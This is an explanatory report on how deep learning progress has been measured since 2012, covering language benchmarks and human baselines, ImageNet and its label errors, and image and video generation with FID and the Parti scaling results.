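# How fast deep learning has improved: vision, games, language and science since 2012

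## How progress in AI is measured and drawn

Deep learning is a method of training neural networks with many layers on data, instead of writing rules by hand. Since about 2012, it has dominated research in artificial intelligence, and its systems have gone from failing many tests to matching or beating people on them. Claims about the speed of this change rest on test scores and on charts that put scores from different tests on a common scale.

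### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its output is another set, such as a score for each label that might fit the photograph. Each layer consists of many small units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results pass to the next layer. The weights and constants, called the network's parameters, start out more or less random, so the first answers are useless.

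Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its answers. In the simplest case, a single parameter, w, multiplies the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w, found with calculus, is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the error. Training therefore raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2, and the squared error drops to 0.64. A few more steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the slope for all of them in one backward pass through the layers. The cycle then repeats with the next examples.

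A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a passage. Developers call its average error on this task the loss. A second stage, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

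Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total doesn't depend on how fast the computers ran. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per piece of training text: two to produce the answer and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A network with a billion parameters and 20 billion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

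### What a benchmark consists of

A low loss means that a network predicts text well. To test whether it can also pass an exam or fix a program, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

*GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation), by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), is a good example of a benchmark. It consists of nine tasks on English sentences. In one, the system must decide whether a film review is favourable; in another, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Each task has training examples, from 634 for the smallest task to 393,000 for the largest, and a separate test set that developers hold out of training. The test set is separate because a large network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, without learning anything useful elsewhere. For some of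 the tasks, the organisers kept the test answers private, so developers had to upload their systems' answers to a website for scoring. If test questions or answers still get into the training data, the score comes out too high, a problem researchers call contamination.

Most GLUE tasks measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, but some use other measures, such as correlation. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, each out of 100, so a task with 146 test items counts as much as one with 391,000.

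Two reference values, the human baseline and the ceiling, help readers interpret such a score. The baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the benchmark. The ceiling is the highest score a system could get, which is nominally 100 but somewhat lower if the answer key contains mistakes. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) ranks text benchmarks by how saturated they are. Writers often call a benchmark "saturated" when they mean only that a system has passed the human baseline, which on GLUE is almost 13 points below the ceiling.

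### The chart with people at zero

The best-known picture of AI progress comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. It has one line per benchmark, running from the first published result towards the human baseline and in many cases across it. Kiela and three co-authors redrew it in 2023, with newer language benchmarks, for the company Contextual AI. The research site Our World in Data republishes the data for twelve benchmarks as *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. The formula is

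position = (score − human) / |starting score − human|

where the starting score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. That first system lands at −1 and people land at 0. Our World in Data multiplies by 100, so its lines start at −100. (For a measure on which lower is better, such as an error rate, the sign has to flip.)

On GLUE, the best system that Wang and colleagues tested scored 70.0, which is 17.1 points below the human score of 87.1 reported in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Later scores are normalized by subtracting the human score and dividing by this gap, so 0 is human performance and −1 is the performance of that first system. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, scored 80.5, which gives (80.5 − 87.1) / 17.1 = −0.39.

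| Date | System | GLUE score | Position on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline at launch | 70.0 | −1.00 |
| 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | −0.39 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 | −0.19 |
| June 2019 | Microsoft's MT-DNN | 87.6 | +0.03 |
| | Human baseline | 87.1 | 0 |
| | Maximum possible | 100 | +0.75 |

A Microsoft system passed the human score on GLUE on 6 June 2019, about fourteen months after the benchmark appeared. Systems took far longer to match people on older benchmarks. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dates from 1998, but Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, which tabulates the chart's data, gives 2018 as the year systems matched people on it. For Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations to transcribe, it gives 2017. The same table gives 2020 for GLUE, which is a year too late. Because of this difference in speed, the chart has long,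 shallow lines on the left and nearly vertical ones on the right.

The steepening is real, but the formula exaggerates it in places. Each line starts when its benchmark is published, so the first scores on a later benchmark already reflect earlier progress. GLUE's first baseline, for example, already used ELMo, a then-new technique for training on large amounts of text beforehand. The formula also scales every starting gap between system and human scores to the same height. A test on which the first system scored 97 and people scored 98 would show as large a gap as GLUE, where the difference was 17 points.

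Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to show that tests stop being useful as models improve. They argued that models could pass the human line and still fail on simple examples that people had written to fool them. Their evidence included a set of sentence pairs that annotators wrote to fool the best models of the day. Systems that scored above 90% on the standard versions of the task could not get past 50% on the harder rounds. Others then used the chart as a quick demonstration of accelerating progress, as Contextual AI noted two years later. It can serve both purposes, but a score above zero, the human line, does not mean that a model is better than people at language.

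### Who set the line, and on which tests

GLUE's human score of 87.1 comes from crowdworkers paid an average of about $17 an hour. Nangia and Bowman gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on at most 500 test items. Because the workers had so little practice, the paper's subtitle describes the score as a conservative estimate. On the Quora task, they scored far below BERT, which had trained on 364,000 examples and could have learned the labelling conventions from them. When the researchers cut BERT's training to 1,000 examples, it scored below the crowdworkers.

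Testing better-qualified people would have moved the line. One GLUE task asks whether a sentence is grammatical and is scored by correlation, so guessing earns 0. The crowdworkers scored 66.4, and a panel of linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. BigBird scored 65.4. With the best launch baseline of 35.0 as the starting point, the formula puts that same BigBird score at −0.03 against the crowdworkers and −0.16 against the linguists.

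*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the human baselines of SuperGLUE, the successor to the GLUE benchmark, and of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 of the test questions, while systems answered all of them. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. For the first version of SQuAD, the "human" score came from comparing one worker's answers with other workers' answers, which probably understated human performance. All of this lowers the human baseline and makes it easier for systems to surpass.

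Averages can also mislead, because one small task can shift the overall score. GLUE's hardest task for machines was a pronoun puzzle with 146 test items, on which BERT scored 65.1%, no better than always giving the most common answer. Microsoft built a special method for this task and reached 89.0%, or about 35 more correct answers. Each task counts for a ninth of the overall score, so those answers added about 2.7 points. Without them, Microsoft's MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9 overall, still below the human score.

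The choice of tests also affects the picture. Nine of the twelve benchmarks that Our World in Data republishes deal with language, reasoning in words or code. Two use images and one uses speech. None covers games, robots or scientific predictions. A benchmark can be included only if it has a human score, because the formula requires one. *HumanVQA* (2026) found no human baseline in the reports behind 52 of 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Many tests would also produce a less dramatic chart. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found steady growth on some benchmarks, long stagnation on others, and stagnation followed by a sudden burst on still others.

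The labels on charts of AI progress describe broader abilities than the tests measure. Our World in Data labels GLUE "language understanding" and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short scene continues, "predictive reasoning". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects to this practice of treating a particular collection of tasks as a general marker of progress. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues cited MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems on which systems still scored only 54.2%, compared with 87% for people. Including MathQA in the chart would have given readers a different impression of AI reasoning.

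### Near the ceiling, and after 2023

Once a line has crossed zero, it can rise only a little further. GLUE's could reach +0.75 at most. If people score 98 on a test and the first system scored 90, the line cannot go above +0.25, however good later systems become. The flat stretch at the top of such a chart therefore carries almost no information about whether AI is still improving.

Mistakes in the answer key further lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Declerck and colleagues give an example from SuperGLUE in which a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true", so a correct answer is marked wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the share of invalid questions on nine well-known benchmarks at between 2% and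 42%. The upper figure is probably too high for a whole test, since the report's graph shows what share of 50 flagged questions were actually invalid, and those were the most suspicious ones. Still, models shouldn't be expected to get perfect scores, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, allows for scores that level off below 100%.

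The chart's most misleading feature now is that its data stop in 2023. Voronoi lists no year in which AI matched people at grade-school mathematics or writing code, because it had not yet done so. By 2025, Stanford HAI reports, the best systems had reached or come close to the human baseline on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. Stanford HAI's own chart runs to 2025 and uses a different scale, showing each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. On that scale, GLUE scores rise from 80% to 101% over fourteen months, which looks much less steep than under the older formula. Another approach drops the human score and measures time horizons, the length of task that a system can finish.

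Because so much depends on the yardstick, this report covers seven areas where progress is measured in very different ways: recognising objects in photographs, generating images and video, Go and chess, video games, language tests, predicting protein structures and the weather, and mathematics. Each has a public record long enough to show where the jumps came. Results are checked against labels that people attached to pictures, wins against champions, protein structures measured in a laboratory, the weather that followed, or proofs that a computer can check. A flaw in one measure therefore need not affect the others, so hurried crowdworkers may explain part of the rise in GLUE scores without explaining any of the progress in Go.

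## Recognising objects in photographs: ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted by what they show. From 2010, its creators ran a yearly contest using part of the collection, in which programs had to name an object in each photograph. Deep learning first beat rival methods by a wide margin in the 2012 contest. Researchers judged progress in computer vision by ImageNet scores for much of the next decade.

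### The contest and its scoring rule

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the test. They picked 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The categories include strawberries, mosques and 120 breeds of dog. The organisers searched for pictures of each category on Flickr and other sites, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the right thing. From 2012 the contest had 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs with public answers, and 100,000 test photographs whose answers stayed private.

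Each photograph has a single label, even if it shows several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture doesn't indicate which one the label names. The organisers therefore let programs give five labels per picture and accepted the answer if any of them matched. Top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which all five labels are wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Top-1 accuracy is stricter, because it counts only the first guess.

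The winners in 2010 and 2011 had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. Both used features that people had designed, which were fixed formulas for summarising the edges and textures in small patches of a picture, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The best entry of this kind in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, so the approach seemed to have stalled. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since the organisers had swapped 90 categories for dog breeds in between.)

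### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label

The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. Its input was a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in all.

The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The network places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies the 363 numbers under it by the matching weights and adds up the results. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole picture. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs.

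For example, a simple filter with weights of −1 and +1 can detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels. If the left pixel has brightness 0.2 and the right one 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.7. Two equal pixels give 0. Swapping the brightnesses, so that the edge runs from light to dark, gives −0.7, which the network then replaces with zero. AlexNet learned its filters' weights during training, and the filters in its first layer came to respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour.

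AlexNet's first layer has only about 35,000 parameters because it uses each filter at every position. If every unit in that layer had its own connection to every input number, the layer would need about 44 billion.

After some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a map, which shrinks the map and makes small shifts in an object's position matter less. The next layer's filters run over these maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges. AlexNet has five such convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. The five most probable categories are the network's answer.

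### What AlexNet combined

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described the system in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Researchers had already combined its main ingredients, convolutional networks and backpropagation, in the 1980s, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many people gave up on them. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on a shortage of labelled data and computing power.

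Training used 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet and ran on two consumer graphics cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. The cards took five to six days to go through the photographs about 90 times.

With 60 million parameters, AlexNet could have memorised much of its training set. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of distinct training pictures by 2,048. They also used dropout, a new technique that switched off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Training was practical partly because of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. On a smaller test, a network with this rule reached a given error rate six times faster than one with the usual S-shaped curve.

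AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, almost 11 points below the runner-up's. That figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. Five networks without the extra data got 16.4%. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures got 18.2%, which was still 8 points below the error of the best hand-designed system.

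### Deeper networks and transformers

By 2013, most entries used deep convolutional networks, and that year's winner, from the company Clarifai, cut the error to 11.7%. Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014. Researchers also learned to match AlexNet's accuracy with far less training compute.

Adding layers helped only up to a point, because very deep networks were difficult to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, got round this with skip connections. An ordinary block of layers takes an input x and has to learn the whole of the desired output, H(x). In their network, ResNet, a connection carries x around the block and adds it back at the end:

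output = F(x) + x

The block now has to learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x. If x is 5 and the best output is 5.2, the layers need to produce 0.2. If a block can't improve on its input, training can push F(x) towards zero and the input passes through unchanged, so adding a block need not make the network worse. This let the team train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as the previous year's VGG networks. A group of ResNets won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

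Vision Transformers dropped the convolutional design. A transformer is a network, first used for text, in which each piece of the input draws on all the others and training determines how much weight each gets. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). After training on large amounts of data, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks and took substantially less compute to train.

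| Year | System | Top-5 error | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Contest winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% | |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | 56.5% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 78.3% |
| 2018 | PNASNet, a convolutional network | 4% | 82.9% |
| 2021 | Best system of the year | | 91% |
| 2022 | Best system of the year | | 91.1% |
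| 2026 | ViT-5, a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet alone | | 86.0% |
| 2026 | Xray-Visual, pre-trained on much more data | 2.6% | 89.3% |

The two columns don't match exactly because contest entries usually averaged several networks, while the top-1 figures for AlexNet, ResNet and PNASNet are for single networks that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), which cites the 0.1-point gain between them as an example of saturation.

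Architecture now makes little difference to the score. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its transformer and 85.5% for the best comparable convolutional network. Higher scores come from larger models first trained on outside data. For *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), researchers left the pre-trained network fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's categories.

### The 5% human error rate

The human error rate of about 5% that made ResNet's 3.57% look superhuman comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong by the top-5 rule. GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same photographs. A second annotator practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author who competed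 against the network, recalls having to learn a lot about dog breeds.

With 1,500 pictures, chance alone could move the 5.1% human error rate by about a point in either direction, but the kinds of errors people made are a larger problem. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes involved telling apart similar animals, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey. Almost half of the second annotator's came from overlooking the right category in the list. GoogLeNet rarely made either kind of mistake because it had trained on hundreds of examples of every category, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the first annotator's errors. At least one annotator was right on 97.6% of the 204 pictures that both labelled. Two people who pooled their knowledge might therefore have had an error rate of about 2.4%, below ResNet's.

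A more careful comparison found that AI reached the level of a well-prepared person about five years later than is usually claimed. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on an experiment with five trained people, and accepted any label that correctly described a picture. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still 4 points ahead of the best model.

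### A fresh set of photographs

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their systems on the same 50,000 validation photographs for years. The systems might have improved on those photographs without getting better at recognising objects. To find out, Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They collected pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the old ones and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions.

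Every model did worse on it, by 11 to 14 points for most of them. PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. In top-5 terms, the best model's drop from 96% to 90% undid about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope matters most for judging progress because it shows whether later models kept their lead on the new pictures. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old pictures to 28.2 on the new ones. If later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old pictures, much of their lead would have disappeared, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the gains were real. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount, but that wouldn't affect the differences between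 models.

Recht and colleagues blamed the drop on slightly harder pictures. For each photograph they had recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. Their main test set averaged 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the original. When they built another set from the pictures with the highest agreement, averaging 93%, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. All the pictures had correct labels, so they took the 14-point difference in accuracy between the two new sets as a sign that the models were brittle.

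*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) disputes that the old and new sets were well matched. About ten workers judged each new picture, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. A photograph that 60% of all workers would select has a 38% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. The candidates from Flickr included many weak pictures, and some got in by luck. The new set was therefore harder than its measured average suggested, and much of the drop in accuracy may reflect that difference.

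Yet Shankar and colleagues found that the people they had trained did equally well on both test sets, while every model did worse on the new one. So even if the new pictures were less typical of their categories, they were no harder for people who knew the categories. The statistical objection explains why the test sets differed, but the models were still sensitive to the difference. Neither side's argument undermines the ranking of the models, which is the better evidence of progress.

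### Errors in the answer key

As scores approached 90%, researchers began to check the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation pictures and used them to grade both the models and the original labels. Some recent models scored higher than the original labels did. Models that improved on the old labels still tended to improve on the new ones, but the correlation was weaker than before.

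Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a version of the test that allows several correct labels. The models were scoring around 97% by then. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. This is evidence that standard scores understated how good the models were, and that the models still made errors that people would not.

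In the largest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs with help from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one category. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a similar American snake, and the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

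In 2014, the contest's organisers checked 1,500 test pictures and found only five wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues probably used different standards, since they taught their annotators to separate similar categories and rewrote definitions that didn't fit the pictures. The 12% therefore depends partly on a judgement about where categories should begin and end.

Correcting the labels barely changed the score of the strongest specialised system, EVA-02, a transformer trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. It scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. Where the old label was among the new ones, EVA-02 was right about 97% of the time. About two-thirds of its remaining errors fall on the 9% of usable pictures where the old label was wrong. These pictures are hard for every model, but the specialised systems lose their lead on them. On those that show a single category,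 EVA-02 got 36% right and OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 got 46%, probably because EVA-02 had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including the mistakes, from the training set. A one-point gain among the top systems may therefore reflect a closer fit to those patterns, but such a fit can't plausibly explain the fall in error rate from 26% to 4%.

### Recognition by general models

Since the contest's heyday, image recognition has become one skill of general multimodal models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. They can name objects without special training on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but they answer in words, which makes them awkward to score against those categories.

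*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the test could change the result by several points or more. Some studies give the model a list of categories and mark any answer outside the list as wrong, even a near-synonym of the right one, which understates the model's accuracy. Others offer a few choices, which overstates it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points when random wrong options were replaced with categories easily confused with the right one.

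Bad labels also lowered the scores of general models. On 625 categories that excluded most of the hard-to-identify wildlife, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4% when Kisel and colleagues corrected the labels, while EVA-02 stayed at 90%. In a follow-up, Kisel and colleagues showed annotators difficult pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

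Specialised systems still score higher on ImageNet than general models. With all the categories included, Volkov and colleagues measured 77.6% for GPT-5.4 on the corrected labels, 14 points behind EVA-02. But a general model can use information that ImageNet training doesn't teach. On pictures where identifying the object requires reading text, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 87%, while EfficientNetV2's, a convolutional network's, fell from 89% to 82%. Researchers now also test general models on questions about what a picture means, with uneven results. GPT-5.4 read analogue clocks correctly only 50.6% of the time, against about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

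## Generating images and video

Many different pictures could satisfy a request for a picture of a dog. Researchers who train networks to make pictures therefore can't measure error against a single correct answer, as they can when training networks to label photographs, and need another method. In 2014, the methods they developed produced blurred grey faces a few dozen pixels wide. Later methods produced detailed scenes that match a written description and, by 2026, video with speech and sound effects.

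### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator receives a picture, x, which may be a real photograph or a generated one, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

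V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator stays fixed and the discriminator's parameters change to raise V, which increases as the discriminator gives higher probabilities to real pictures and lower ones to generated pictures. In the second, the discriminator stays fixed and the generator's parameters change to lower V. Backpropagation carries the slope through the discriminator to the generated pixels, and then into the generator. The discriminator supplies the correction that a label would supply in ordinary training.

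Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated picture 0.2. Then V = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives its picture 0.6, V drops to −1.02. Once generated pictures are indistinguishable from real ones, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and V is −1.39.

The first GAN produced grey faces 48 pixels square, with blurred eyes and mouths. By the end of 2018, Nvidia's StyleGAN produced colour faces 1,024 pixels square, with individual hairs and visible skin texture, although some had an earring on only one ear or a smeared background. GANs worked best when all the training pictures showed the same kind of thing. Training could also collapse, so that the generator produced near-copies of a few successful pictures whatever random numbers it received.

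### Diffusion and text prompts

Diffusion models, which overtook GANs in about 2021, break the job into small steps that do have right answers. A program takes a training picture, adds random noise and trains a network to predict the noise. Since the program added the noise itself, it can check the prediction exactly. For each pixel,

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

where a is close to 1 for a slightly noisy picture and close to 0 for one that is almost all noise. With a = 0.25, an original value of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about 0.05. The network's output for that pixel should be −0.4, and the squared difference from −0.4 is its error. A single pixel doesn't contain enough information to work this out, so the network has to learn how neighbouring pixels in real pictures go together.

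Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cleaner picture goes back into the network, often for dozens of rounds. Early rounds set the layout and later ones fill in detail. A video model can process a whole block of frames this way at once.

To make the picture follow a prompt, developers also feed the network a numerical version of each training picture's caption. They blank out some of the captions, so that the network learns to work without one too. During generation it makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, give the rule, called classifier-free guidance, which amounts to

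output = prediction without caption + λ × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.2 and 0.3, a λ of 3 gives 0.5. Higher values of λ make the picture match the prompt more closely but reduce variety.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, both from 2022, are diffusion models with this kind of guidance. To show the change since then, Stanford HAI compares the results of eight versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, for the prompt "a hyper-realistic image of Harry Potter". The first versions, from 2022, drew a cartoonish, distorted face, while the later ones produced images that could pass for film stills.

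### Fréchet inception distance

The standard automatic score for generated pictures is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones, and lower is better. Each picture goes through Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which reduces it to 2,048 numbers called features. The program then calculates the average m of these features over each set, and a table C of how much they vary and vary together:

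FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the feature averages 5 with a spread of 2 in real photographs, and 6 with a spread of 1 in generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A collapsed GAN scores badly because its nearly identical images have too little spread, even if each one looks good.

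Yu and colleagues collected the scores below on MS-COCO, a set of photographs with short captions. None of the systems trained on MS-COCO.

| Year | System | Method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | DALL-E | Predicts codes for parts of a picture | about 28 |
| 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | 12.2 |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | 10.4 |
| 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | 7.3 |
| 2022 | Parti | Predicts codes for parts of a picture | 7.2 |
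| | Real photographs picked at random | | 2.5 |

FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, so the randomly picked photographs in the last row get the best score even though they have nothing to do with the captions. When Yu and colleagues instead retrieved the real photograph that best fitted each caption, the score worsened to 6.8. The search had returned some photographs repeatedly, with only 17,782 different ones for 30,000 captions.

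FID can also rank systems in the wrong order. On a set of longer descriptions, the older system XMC-GAN scored 14.1 after training on that set, better than the 16.0 that Google's Parti scored without training on it. Yu and colleagues compared the two systems' pictures side by side, found Parti's much better, and warned against relying on FID alone.

In a human evaluation of the image generator Parti, five annotators voted on each pair of pictures. For realism, Parti beat XMC-GAN on 91.7% of MS-COCO captions and real photographs fetched by search on 45.2%. By 2022, people had trouble telling Parti's pictures from photographs, at least for everyday scenes at low resolution.

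### Parti at four sizes

Parti is also a good test of how much a larger network helps by itself. It works much like a translation program, and uses neither a GAN nor diffusion to compose a picture. One network compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 codes, each from a list of 8,192. A transformer reads the prompt and predicts the 1,024 codes one at a time, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

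Yu and colleagues trained the transformer at 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. As the size increased, the FID fell from 14.1 to 10.7, then 8.1, then 7.2. They also gave all four versions the same prompts and had a separate model pick the best of 16 attempts each time.

One prompt asked for a blue Porsche 356 in front of a yellow brick wall. The 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean, convincing blend of several 1960s two-seaters, but no such car ever existed. Only the 20-billion-parameter model drew the right car. Another prompt asked for a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses outside the Sydney Opera House, holding a sign that says "Welcome Friends!" The 20-billion-parameter model composed the scene properly and got the lettering right, which the 3-billion-parameter model did not. The larger model also correctly drew the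 back of a violin and exactly four cats around a dog. For an astronaut riding a horse past water lilies, the 3-billion-parameter model was sometimes just as good.

People's votes followed the same pattern. On a set of more than 1,600 varied prompts, they judged that the largest model's pictures matched the prompt better than the 3-billion-parameter model's in 62.7% of comparisons. Its lead was especially clear on prompts involving writing and symbols, but it had no lead on fruit, vegetables and plants. The FID improved by only 0.9 between these two sizes, probably because MS-COCO's captions average about ten words and describe ordinary scenes, so better spelling in the pictures would barely affect the score.

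The largest model differed from the smaller ones mainly in size, but its text-reading part also had extra training beforehand, which had helped only slightly at 3 billion parameters. A larger network also uses more training compute on each picture. Still, the training error fell with each increase in size, as scaling laws would predict, and spelling did not require a new method.

The pictures in Parti's gallery are better than its typical results. Yu and colleagues describe writing a prompt, looking at the output, then rewording the prompt and trying again, a process they call "growing the cherry tree". Showcase pictures from other models may also be better than their typical results.

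### From two-second clips to long videos

Video is harder because objects must also stay the same from frame to frame. In 2019, DeepMind's DVD-GAN generated clips of up to 48 frames, about two seconds, at up to 256 by 256 pixels. Viewers could often tell what was going on, but arms and faces warped as people moved. In February 2024, OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its model Sora. In one, a woman walks down a wet Tokyo street with neon signs reflected in the puddles. The scene looks like real footage, but at one point her legs swap sides mid-stride.

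Google announced Gemini Omni at its 2026 I/O conference. The model accepts text, pictures, sound and video. One sample clip in Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* follows a marble down a chain-reaction track in a continuous shot. 9to5Google, a news site, found the marble's movement believable and the sound of each bounce convincing. Another prompt is for a video of 26 objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, each shown for about nine frames beside a handwritten slip with its letter. Google selected its own samples, so they show what the model can do on a good attempt.

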